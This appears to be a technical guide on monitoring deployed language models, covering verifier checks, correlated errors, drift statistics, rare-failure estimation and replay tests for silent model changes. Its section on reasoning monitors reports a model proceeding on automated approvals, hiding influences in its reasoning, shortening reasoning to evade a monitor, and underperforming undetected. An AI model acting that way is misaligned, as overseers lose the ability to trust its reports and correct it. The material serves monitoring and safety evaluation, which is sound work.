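| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Comparing the verifier's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples, no verifier | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

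Asking these small verifiers whether an answer was true barely worked. Having the verifier answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked best in three of the four columns, although it takes more computation. The GSM8K result is less useful than it looks because one verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 90% of those problems, while some of the models it checked solved 24% to 37%. When the gap is that large, the operator would do better to serve the verifier's answer.

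CMP can penalise a correct answer because the verifier would have worded it differently. It also fails when both models lack the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the two models were almost equally accurate, and CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Mistral's own token entropy had an AUROC of 0.847 on the same answers.

### Errors that models share

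A second model is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

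Correlated errors make a disagreement check less effective. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on about 10 of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on about 3. Comparing answers then exposes about 97 of the first model's 100 errors. If the second model is wrong on 50 of those 100 questions, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, the comparison misses 30 errors.

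Judge models have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with those of another model, the judge. They found that the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it made the same error.

Adding more models has limited benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select the right answer.

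Choosing models whose answers look different may not help either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models and corrected their shared errors for chance. The excess agreement was 0.141 for the pairs whose open-ended answers were most similar in meaning and 0.139 for the least similar. They also measured similarity by how much one model's text helped a compression program shrink another's, after removing the effect of which characters each model used. By this measure, excess agreement fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Since even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, an operator should measure shared errors on labelled examples from the actual task.

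### Reading the model's written reasoning

A monitor, usually another language model, can check a reasoning model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs of a problem, such as a plan to get around a restriction. The monitored model writes this text itself, but even a single run's chain of thought may contain information that the answer does not.

A model's reasoning can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated, which would not have been clear from its actions alone.

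OpenAI tested how much a monitor can learn from different parts of a run. The monitor, an earlier model called GPT-5.6 Sol, read only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything, and then answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers planted a hint or a patient's opinion and asked the monitor whether it had influenced Astra's answer. The score combined the monitor's detection rate with the share of cases without the behavior that it correctly did not flag.

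OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length. But in tests that included a patient's opinion, when the opinion had changed Astra's answer, its reasoning still gave reasons that looked independent of it.

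Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, but this is not entirely reassuring, partly because Astra hid its misbehavior less well in one test. Both models leaked confidential figures in that test, and Astra put them in more conspicuous places. Monitors that read everything generally did worse on Astra.

Astra could also evade monitoring when OpenAI told it to. Just telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes led it to write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. It could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its own reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid meaningful reasoning inside unrelated text. It also stresses that the evasion results come largely from tests with instructions to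 evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

The cause of the increase in control is uncertain. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation without writing text. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the increase. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried more about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning became unreadable.

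Operators should therefore treat suspicious reasoning as evidence of a problem, but they should not treat clean or missing reasoning as evidence of safety. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the model's reasoning and actions together on all external traffic in which the model uses tools. Outside testers may also lack access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison.

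### Combining two stages

Judge models and reasoning monitors are expensive to run on every request. A large judge would cost $10,000 to $30,000 per million requests, based on vLLM's estimate of $0.01 to $0.03 per verdict. Operators therefore often run a cheap check on every output and a better one on the outputs it flags.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The first and second stages each catch 90% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones. The operator acts only if both stages flag a request.

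| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second, independent errors | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| After the second, 10% of harmless flags confirmed | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |

In the last row, the second stage wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless requests it receives instead of 1%. Reviewers then have to read about 1,080 requests instead of 180 to find the same 81 harmful ones.

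This is a realistic risk because the harmless requests that the first stage flags tend to be ones that look harmful. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised far more false alarms on harmless security questions than on ordinary coding prompts. If a probe passes on mostly security questions, the false-alarm rate on those questions predicts the second stage's performance better than the rate on coding prompts does. An operator should therefore measure the second stage's false-alarm rate on requests that the first stage has flagged, not on general traffic.

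The second stage's threshold also needs to be set using the selected cases. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) points out that when nearly all of these cases are of one kind, a classifier with a threshold chosen for general traffic can do worse than giving every case the same verdict. In the example with independent errors, the second stage makes 109 mistakes (9 missed attacks and 100 false alarms), while calling every case harmless would make only 90. The second stage is still worthwhile if a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, but the total number of mistakes doesn't reflect that difference.

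The second stage cannot catch the 10 harmful requests that the first stage missed. If the first stage is a confidence score, those misses include confident errors that a source check or a different model might have caught. The operator can lower the first stage's threshold, or send a random sample of unflagged requests to the second stage to estimate how many the first stage misses.

Some systems send the second checker the cases the first was uncertain about, instead of the ones it flagged. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline that sends a request to a slower classifier if the faster one's score is close to its threshold. A wider margin sends more requests to the slower classifier and misses fewer harmful ones. Widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 hardly changed F1 in four of five areas. In the fifth, toxic language, the threshold was also 0.15, so the wider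 margin sent most requests to the slower classifier.

Stages that differ from each other are less likely to make the same errors. OpenAI keeps Astra's training to refuse dangerous biology requests separate from the classifiers that screen the same traffic, so that a single weakness is less likely to affect both. Even classifiers with different designs may learn the same labelling mistakes if they are trained on the same examples.

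## Statistics over many inputs and outputs

An operator can also look for evidence in the records of many requests. When the model samples, some of the variation in live traffic is chance. With fully deterministic serving, the output depends only on what goes into the run:

output = f(message, context, system)

The context is what the surrounding software adds to the user's message, such as earlier turns, retrieved documents or today's date. The system includes the model's weights, its standing instructions and the serving software. If this week's outputs look different from last week's, at least one of the user messages, the context and the system has changed, and the operator has to compare inputs and outputs across requests to find out which.

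Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes recording each interaction as a prompt, a response and any later feedback, then reducing it to a score that the operator can follow over time. A change in the score can show that the system's behaviour has changed, but usually not which answers are wrong. This method can also miss an error that has been there from the start, because the error doesn't cause a change in the score.

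### Signals to record

| Signal | How to measure it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input topics | Group the inputs by their embeddings and count each group's share | New users or new uses |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Share of inputs farther from their nearest reference input than 99% of normal traffic | Material the operator never tested |
| Output length | Tokens per answer | A new model, new instructions or cut-off answers |
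| Refusal rate | Share of answers that a classifier labels as refusals | A new safety policy or riskier requests |
| Tool calls | Calls per request and share that return an error | A broken tool or an agent stuck in a loop |
| Repetition | Share of each answer made up of repeated phrases | Repetition loops |
| User corrections | Edits, complaints and reworded questions | Worse answers or more demanding users |
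| Human review | Error rate in a random sample that people check | A real change in quality |

Only the last row measures correctness directly, and it is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, reviewers need to check about 2,300 answers from each period. At 200 answers a day, that takes about 12 days per period.

User feedback is easier to collect but biased. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop participant's warning that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Deterministic decoding also changes how users react to a bad answer. Resending the question returns the same text, so a rewording of it a minute later is probably a better sign of dissatisfaction than an exact repeat.

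### Changed inputs or changed responses

Suppose the overall refusal rate rises from 2% to 4%. The model may have become stricter, or users may be asking more of the questions that it always refused. The operator can tell these apart by dividing requests into types and computing the refusal rate for each type.

| | Before: share of traffic | Before: refused | New inputs: share | New inputs: refused | New responses: share | New responses: refused |
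|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 95% | 1% | 85% | 1% | 95% | 2% |
| Security questions | 5% | 21% | 15% | 21% | 5% | 42% |
| All requests | 100% | 2% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 4% |

If w and r are a type's old share and refusal rate, and w′ and r′ the new ones, the total change splits into two parts:

change = Σ (w′ − w) · r + Σ w′ · (r′ − r)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of inputs, and the second is the effect of new responses to the same types of input. When only the inputs change, the first sum is 2 percentage points and the second is zero. When only the responses change, the first is zero and the second is 2 percentage points.

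*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) similarly recommends grouping production requests by meaning and measuring how far each group's distribution of responses has moved from the previous period or from an original baseline. Comparing against the original baseline reveals slow drift better. If the refusal rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, no single week looks unusual, but after 20 weeks the rate has doubled to 4%.

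Grouping treats all the requests in a group as equivalent, which may be wrong. If users start asking riskier security questions, the refusal rate in that group rises even though the model is the same. Deterministic decoding allows a stricter comparison. If the same message and context produce different outputs in the two periods, the system must have changed. Common questions provide such pairs without extra work, although a date in the context can prevent exact matches. The operator has to exclude cached answers, because they may come from the old model.

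### Comparing two periods

For a numerical signal such as output length, the operator can use the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects changes in the average, the spread or the shape of a distribution:

1. Draw n requests at random from a reference period and n from the current period, all of one input type.
2. Measure the length of each output.
3. For every length v, compute the share of outputs no longer than v in each sample, F_ref(v) and F_now(v).
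4. Find the largest gap, D = max |F_ref(v) − F_now(v)|.
5. Report a change if D exceeds 1.36 · √(2/n), which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

With 1,000 requests per period, the threshold is 0.061. If 50% of the reference outputs had at most 200 tokens and only 42% of the current outputs do, D is at least 0.08, which exceeds the threshold and counts as a change.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used this test to tell language models apart by features of their text, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They collected 100 fictional reviews for each of 20 prompts from each of five OpenAI models. This design needs sampling, because a deterministic model would return the same review 100 times for each prompt. The operator of such a model has to get variety from different inputs.

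Testing several signals at once produces more false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. Fisher's method combines the tests' p-values, which are the probabilities of seeing differences at least this large by chance. If two tests give p-values of 0.04 and 0.05, neither is below the corrected limit of 0.025, but Fisher's combined p-value is 0.014. Fisher's method assumes the tests are independent, and two features of the same texts are often correlated, so it can overstate the evidence.

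For a yes-or-no signal such as refusal, the operator can compare the two shares directly:

z = (p_now − p_ref) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

where p̄ is the average of the two shares, and report a change if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test needs about 1,140 requests in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Very large samples have the opposite problem. With a million requests per period, the test would report a rise from 2.00% to 2.04%, which hardly matters to anyone. The operator should therefore also decide in advance how large a change is worth acting on.

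### Detecting a change as it happens

Running this test every week for a year gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93. The operator also learns nothing until each period ends. A sequential test updates after every request, with a threshold that accounts for the repeated looks. CUSUM, whose running total the repetition detector borrowed for a single text, works as follows on traffic:

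1. Estimate the normal refusal rate p₀ and choose a rate p₁ that should trigger an alarm. Here they are 2% and 4%.
2. Start a total S at zero.
3. Add ln(p₁/p₀) = 0.693 for each refusal. For every other answer, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = −0.0206.
4. If S falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold b.

One refusal raises S by about as much as 34 ordinary answers lower it. Before the reset in step 4, the average change in S is −0.0063 per request at a refusal rate of 2%, and +0.0079 at 4%. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the size of this drift depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. S therefore climbs faster after a change when the old and new behaviour differ more.

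The next table gives approximate averages for this example. The delay is counted from the first request after the change, with S starting at zero. The last two columns assume 1,000 independent requests a day.

| Threshold b | Requests between false alarms | Requests until a real change triggers an alarm | Days between false alarms | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,000 | 540 | 29 | 0.5 |
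| 7 | 220,000 | 790 | 220 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1,600,000 | 1,040 | 1,600 | 1.0 |

Each increase of 2 in the threshold makes false alarms about seven times rarer and adds only about 250 requests to the delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general rule that, for a threshold b, the time between false alarms grows like eᵇ, while the delay grows only in proportion to b. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) notes that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given time between false alarms.

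These results assume that p₀ is right. If the normal rate is really 3%, the total drifts upwards and the monitor with b = 7 raises a false alarm after about 2,800 requests. An estimate of p₀ from 1,000 requests can occasionally be off by a full percentage point, so the operator should use a larger sample. A real rise to 3% instead of 4% would also take about 2,800 requests to detect.

To separate changes in the inputs from changes in the responses, the operator can run one CUSUM for each type of request. If twenty CUSUMs each raised a false alarm every 220 days, together they would raise one about every 11 days, so each needs a higher threshold than a single monitor would. After an alarm, Xie suggests recalibrating, auditing, switching to a fallback or suspending the affected feature. The operator may also need to recalculate any accuracy guarantees from before the change.

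The choice of score can matter more than how it is accumulated. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point where invented content begins within one answer. A standard CUSUM took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, while a better model that scored each token separately, with no running total, took 18.

### Evidence from deployed systems

All the tests above require the operator to choose a signal in advance, and the wrong choice can miss the change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor choose its own signal as it goes. Before each new item arrives, it uses past items to guess what has changed, such as "reviews mention the atmosphere more often". It then compares the new item's score on that guess with the average for a small set of items from before the change. If rₜ is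 the difference and λ a small positive number, the evidence is

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ)

If nothing has changed, rₜ is zero on average and M grows by about 1 per item. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, false alarms are therefore at least about 1,000 items apart on average, whatever the monitor guesses. If a guess is right, rₜ tends to be positive and M grows much faster. The guarantee becomes exact only as the comparison set grows very large, but 30 items were enough in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

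They tried the method on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, using drafts and clinicians' edits from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Every adaptive monitor detected the change faster than the monitors with a fixed signal. After the update, the drafts were more concise, and clinicians restructured them or deleted unnecessary material less often.

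Clinicians may make fewer edits because the drafts are better or because they are checking less carefully, and the edit rate alone doesn't show which. In this case many rheumatologists said the notes had improved. The test replayed records around one update whose date the team already knew, so it doesn't show how many unexplained alarms the method would raise over a year of live use. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that items are independent, but notes by the same clinician about the same patients may not be.

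Official guidance does not yet specify which statistics or thresholds to use. Rao and colleagues' report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Workshop participants repeatedly said they lacked trusted standards and wanted guidance. For functionality, the report lists setting baselines and thresholds, detecting drift and finding reliable correct answers as unsolved problems, and it leaves the solutions to later work.

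The report argues for monitoring partly because models can respond differently to the same input. Deterministic decoding removes that reason, but the report also cites changing inputs and new settings of use, and those reasons still apply.

### What counts as independent evidence

Suppose reviewers check n independently drawn requests and find no failures. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

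q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 requests, the bound is about 0.1%. If the 3,000 results came from running 600 requests five times each on a deterministic system, the repeats add no information, as with any fault that depends on the prompt. The sample size is therefore 600, and the bound is 0.5%.

Live traffic is often between these extremes. One client may send 50 similar requests in a minute, and if the model fails on one it will probably fail on others. For groups of m requests whose failures have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

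n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Five identical runs have ρ = 1, which gives an effective sample size of 3,000/5 = 600. With bursts of 50 and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 requests count as about 278 independent requests, and the bound rises to about 1.1%. The operator can estimate ρ from past failures or, more simply, draw one request per client. Drawing one per client measures a different quantity, though, because a client with a million requests then counts as much as a client with one.

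Bursts also cause false alarms. In the CUSUM example with b = 7, a single client whose program resends a refused request 11 times would trigger the alarm, since 11 · 0.693 = 7.6, which is above 7. Counting each distinct input once per client per day prevents this.

Two identical requests in a sample can still count as independent evidence. If the operator draws at random from all traffic, a popular question may come up twice, and both draws help to estimate the share of requests that fail. Draws are not independent when one makes another more likely, as when the operator runs a chosen prompt five times or takes every request from a single busy minute.

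The bound also depends on the reviewers and the traffic. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, a bound of 0.1% on the failures they would notice becomes a bound of 0.125% on all failures. If next month's users ask different questions, a clean sample from this month doesn't give a valid bound for next month.

### One error can reach many users

A deterministic error reaches everyone who sends the same input in the same context, so the harm it does depends on how common that input is. If the model answers a question wrongly and that question makes up 0.5% of a million daily requests, it gives the wrong answer 5,000 times a day.

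Identical outputs also make review more efficient, because checking the answer to a common input once covers every user who sends that input. If the 200 most common inputs account for 30% of requests, 200 reviews cover 30% of the traffic until the system or context changes. A random sample of 200 requests would typically contain about 60 from that group, many of them repeats. The operator still needs a random sample of the other 70%, where most inputs may occur only once.

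### Failures that no sample contains

To bound a failure rate at one in a million, reviewers would have to check three million independent requests and find no failures. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to appear in any sample reviewers could practically check.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a randomly drawn input would make a model output a particular token. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness was in the input. Their three models were tiny, with one, two and four layers, and the inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of English words. For each model and distribution, they found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000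 and one in a billion. Each estimation method they tested could use only 65,536 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights each success to correct for the difference between the search and normal traffic. If an input has probability p(x) in normal traffic and q(x) in the search, each success counts as p(x)/q(x). Suppose the search finds 100 successes in 10,000 runs, and each successful input is 10,000 times as likely in the search as in normal traffic. The estimated probability of the token in normal traffic is then 100/10,000 · 1/10,000, or one in a million.

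A second approach, quadratic logit decomposition, can estimate the token's probability even if no sampled run produces it. It splits the model's last activations on each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. The 65,536 runs then give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the token. If the token needs two conditions that each hold in one run in 1,000, the sample may not include a run with both, but about one combination in a million will have both. The method works only if the two parts are roughly independent.

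Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But searching for inputs can fail completely. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an operator would not know. Without this adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the decomposition tended to overestimate.

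Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates variants of them, and repeats. If one in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Its estimates were more often centred on the truth but varied more from token to token. It did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older decomposition did better because it erred on the high side, which may suit an operator worried about catastrophic failures.

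None of these methods is ready for a deployed service. A harmful answer is usually many tokens long, and real users don't choose their words independently from a known distribution. Importance sampling needs the probability of each input, which nobody knows for live traffic.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model would give a specific harmful output if it sampled. They then used the ten highest values of p to predict the highest value in a much larger set of queries. They assumed that −ln p for the highest p falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the highest p is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000, −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Two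 more falls of a third bring it to 4.1, so the highest p among 100,000 queries should be about 1.7%.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close, and about a third were too low.

These forecasts are for a model that samples, but they can help predict failures under greedy decoding. If the harmful output is a single token with a probability above 0.5, greedy decoding will always pick it, so the greedy failure rate is at least the forecast share of such queries. No such simple rule exists for longer outputs. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so the kind of traffic shift that CUSUM detects would invalidate the forecast.

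## Replaying fixed prompts to detect changes in the model

Detecting drift from live traffic statistics often takes hundreds of requests, partly because the mix of requests keeps changing. Replay removes that source of variation. The operator records a request and its output, runs the same request again later and compares the two outputs. If serving is fully deterministic and nothing has changed, the outputs match exactly, so a single mismatch is enough to raise an alarm.

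Without such a check, a fault in the serving software can go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which stopped Anthropic's software from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to some English prompts and went undetected for weeks.

### How to run an exact replay

1. Record the complete input as the model received it, including standing instructions, earlier turns, retrieved documents, tool results and the date.
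2. Record the version of the weights, the serving software, the hardware and the settings, along with the output as a list of tokens.
3. Run the recorded input again after every update, or at fixed intervals, with the answer cache switched off.
4. Compare the two outputs token by token and find the first difference. Later differences reveal little, because by then the model was continuing a different text.
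5. Restore the old components until the recorded output comes back.

If eight components changed in an update and one of them caused the mismatch, the operator can find it in three replays by restoring half of the remaining candidates before each replay. The log-probabilities at the first differing token can also help identify the cause. If the two tokens had nearly equal log-probabilities before the update, a new driver or kernel could have changed which one ranked first. New weights or a changed instruction is more likely if the gap was wide.

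A match is evidence that the system hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. If a model gives Istanbul as Turkey's capital in both March and May, it passes the replay even though the answer is wrong. A match on one prompt is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because many changes leave most outputs unchanged.

### Why near-ties reveal small changes

Greedy decoding outputs a different token only if a change reverses the order of the top candidates. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits. If a change adds d₁ to the first logit and d₂ to the second, the second token overtakes the first only if

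d₂ − d₁ > g

The logit gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" was 1, and the gap between "eggs" and "butter" was about 0.002. An update that raises the second token's logit by 0.05 relative to the first changes the recipe answer but not the capital answer. An update of the same size in the other direction changes neither. Checking a single near-tie therefore misses about half of all small changes, but checking ten that move independently would miss only one in 1,024.

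Long outputs are more sensitive to changes in the model than short ones because each token is another chance of a near-tie, where a small change can alter which token is chosen. Recorded logits are even more sensitive. If a server reproduces its logits exactly, a small update to the weights will usually change some of them even if every token stays the same.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, worked out how sensitivity depends on temperature when the model samples. For two candidate tokens, their formula for the strength of the signal in one sampled token reduces to

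signal = p(1 − p) · d² / T²

where p is the probability of the first token, d is a small change in the gap and T is the temperature. The number of samples needed to detect the change is inversely proportional to the signal.

| Temperature | Signal at an exact tie | Signal at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 d² | 0.20 d² |
| 0.1 | 25 d² | 0.005 d² |
| 0.01 | 2,500 d² | practically zero |

At a temperature of 1, the two prompts are almost equally useful. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from the prompt with the tie grows without limit, while the signal from the other prompt disappears.

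### Finding near-ties from the text alone

A customer who sees only text can't read the gap between logits. Chauvin and colleagues get around this with a method named B3IT, which uses the variation that remains on ordinary servers at temperature zero:

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at temperature zero, and look at the first output token.
2. Keep the prompts that produced more than one token. These are probably near-ties.
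3. Send each of them 50 times to record how often each token appears.
4. To test for a change, send five of these prompts three times each and compare the new shares with the recorded ones.

Trying each prompt three times is a compromise. If two tokens are equally likely, two tries produce different tokens 50% of the time, and three tries produce both tokens 75% of the time. A fourth try is worthwhile only if more than 75% of the candidate prompts are near-ties. In tests on nine open-weight models, between 0.5% and 6% were.

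The comparison in step 4 uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and the new model always produces one of them, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would also produce the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough to show a change. With five such prompts, this would happen on all of them by chance only about once in 1,000 tests.

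Chauvin and colleagues altered the nine models, which had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them, removing weights and adding random noise to the weights. B3IT detected these changes with an AUROC of 0.9, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that uses only text reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Even for a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUROC was 0.87.

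An AUROC of 0.9 is modest for a test that runs 8,760 times a year, since a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 88 false alarms. The group monitored 53 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) once a day for 23 days, counting only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found eight. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters went to a different model with 14 billion.

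B3IT can't find near-ties on a fully deterministic server, because every prompt returns the same token all three times and step 2 keeps none of them. An operator with access to log-probabilities can select prompts whose top two tokens are almost equally likely, and then one replay of each is enough. Customers who see only the text output of a deterministic model can replay more prompts and generate longer outputs. Near-ties have to be found again for each new model, because one model's near-ties were hardly more likely than other prompts to be near-ties in another.

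### Tracking log-probabilities

Log-probabilities show a change even when the top token stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one output token with the log-probabilities of the top candidates, usually 20. On ordinary servers these numbers fluctuate, so the method compares averages:

1. Collect N responses from each of two periods. The main tests used N = 10.
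2. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest log-probability in that response.
3. Compute S, the average absolute difference between the two periods across tokens.
4. Shuffle the 2N responses into two random groups many times and recompute S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

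If the averages for three tokens move from −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 to −0.45, −1.35 and −2.43, S is (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.02)/3 = 0.04. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a value that high, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed. If serving is bit-for-bit repeatable, steps 2 to 4 are unnecessary, because any difference between two responses to the same prompt indicates a change.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models.

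| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the distributions of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting the new responses for one test takes ten hours. A complete test every hour would cost about $1.40, much closer to B3IT's $2.20 for hourly tests.

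The tracking method reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions were reliable only when at least one weight in 16 was removed, and the comparison of longer answers only when at least half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One step of LoRA moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

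The group also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They used a strict threshold, flagging a change only when S exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. Nobody confirmed the changes. Of the providers the group asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. One of the 37 was probably superficial, because the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

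Only 23% of the endpoints the group could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. A provider could also evade the test by recognising the prompt "x" or caching its log-probabilities, though using several ordinary-looking prompts makes this harder. Because the test checks only one token, it can miss a change that appears later in the text, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. Replaying the full output would reveal such a change.

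### What imperfect determinism costs

In Khatri's tests in the bfloat16 format, changing the batch size alone altered the first token on 2.1% of prompts. An operator who replays 200 prompts under those conditions should expect 200 · 0.021 = 4.2 false alarms, and has a 1.4% chance of seeing none. Comparing longer outputs would give more false alarms, since a quarter of the texts differed by the 20th token, or about 50 in 200.

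The operator can set the alarm at ten or more mismatches, which chance alone would produce in about 1% of tests if the prompts vary independently. But this threshold makes small changes harder to detect. Suppose an update alters the first token on 1% of prompts. With exact determinism, 200 replays have an 87% chance of at least one mismatch, and any mismatch proves there was a change. With the noise and the higher threshold, the chance of an alarm is about 9%.

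Controlling the batch is a better way to reduce false alarms than removing the prompts whose outputs often vary, because those prompts are the near-ties that detect small changes best. The operator can reserve a copy of the system and run all 200 prompts on it in the same fixed batches each time. On a busy server, a batch-invariant engine achieves the same result.

A reserved copy can miss a fault that affects only some of the live servers. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If each replay independently had a 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, and always showed a mismatch there, 20 replays would have a 97% chance of exposing the fault. Repeated runs are useful even with greedy decoding, because they test different servers.

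### Checking that a provider runs the stated model

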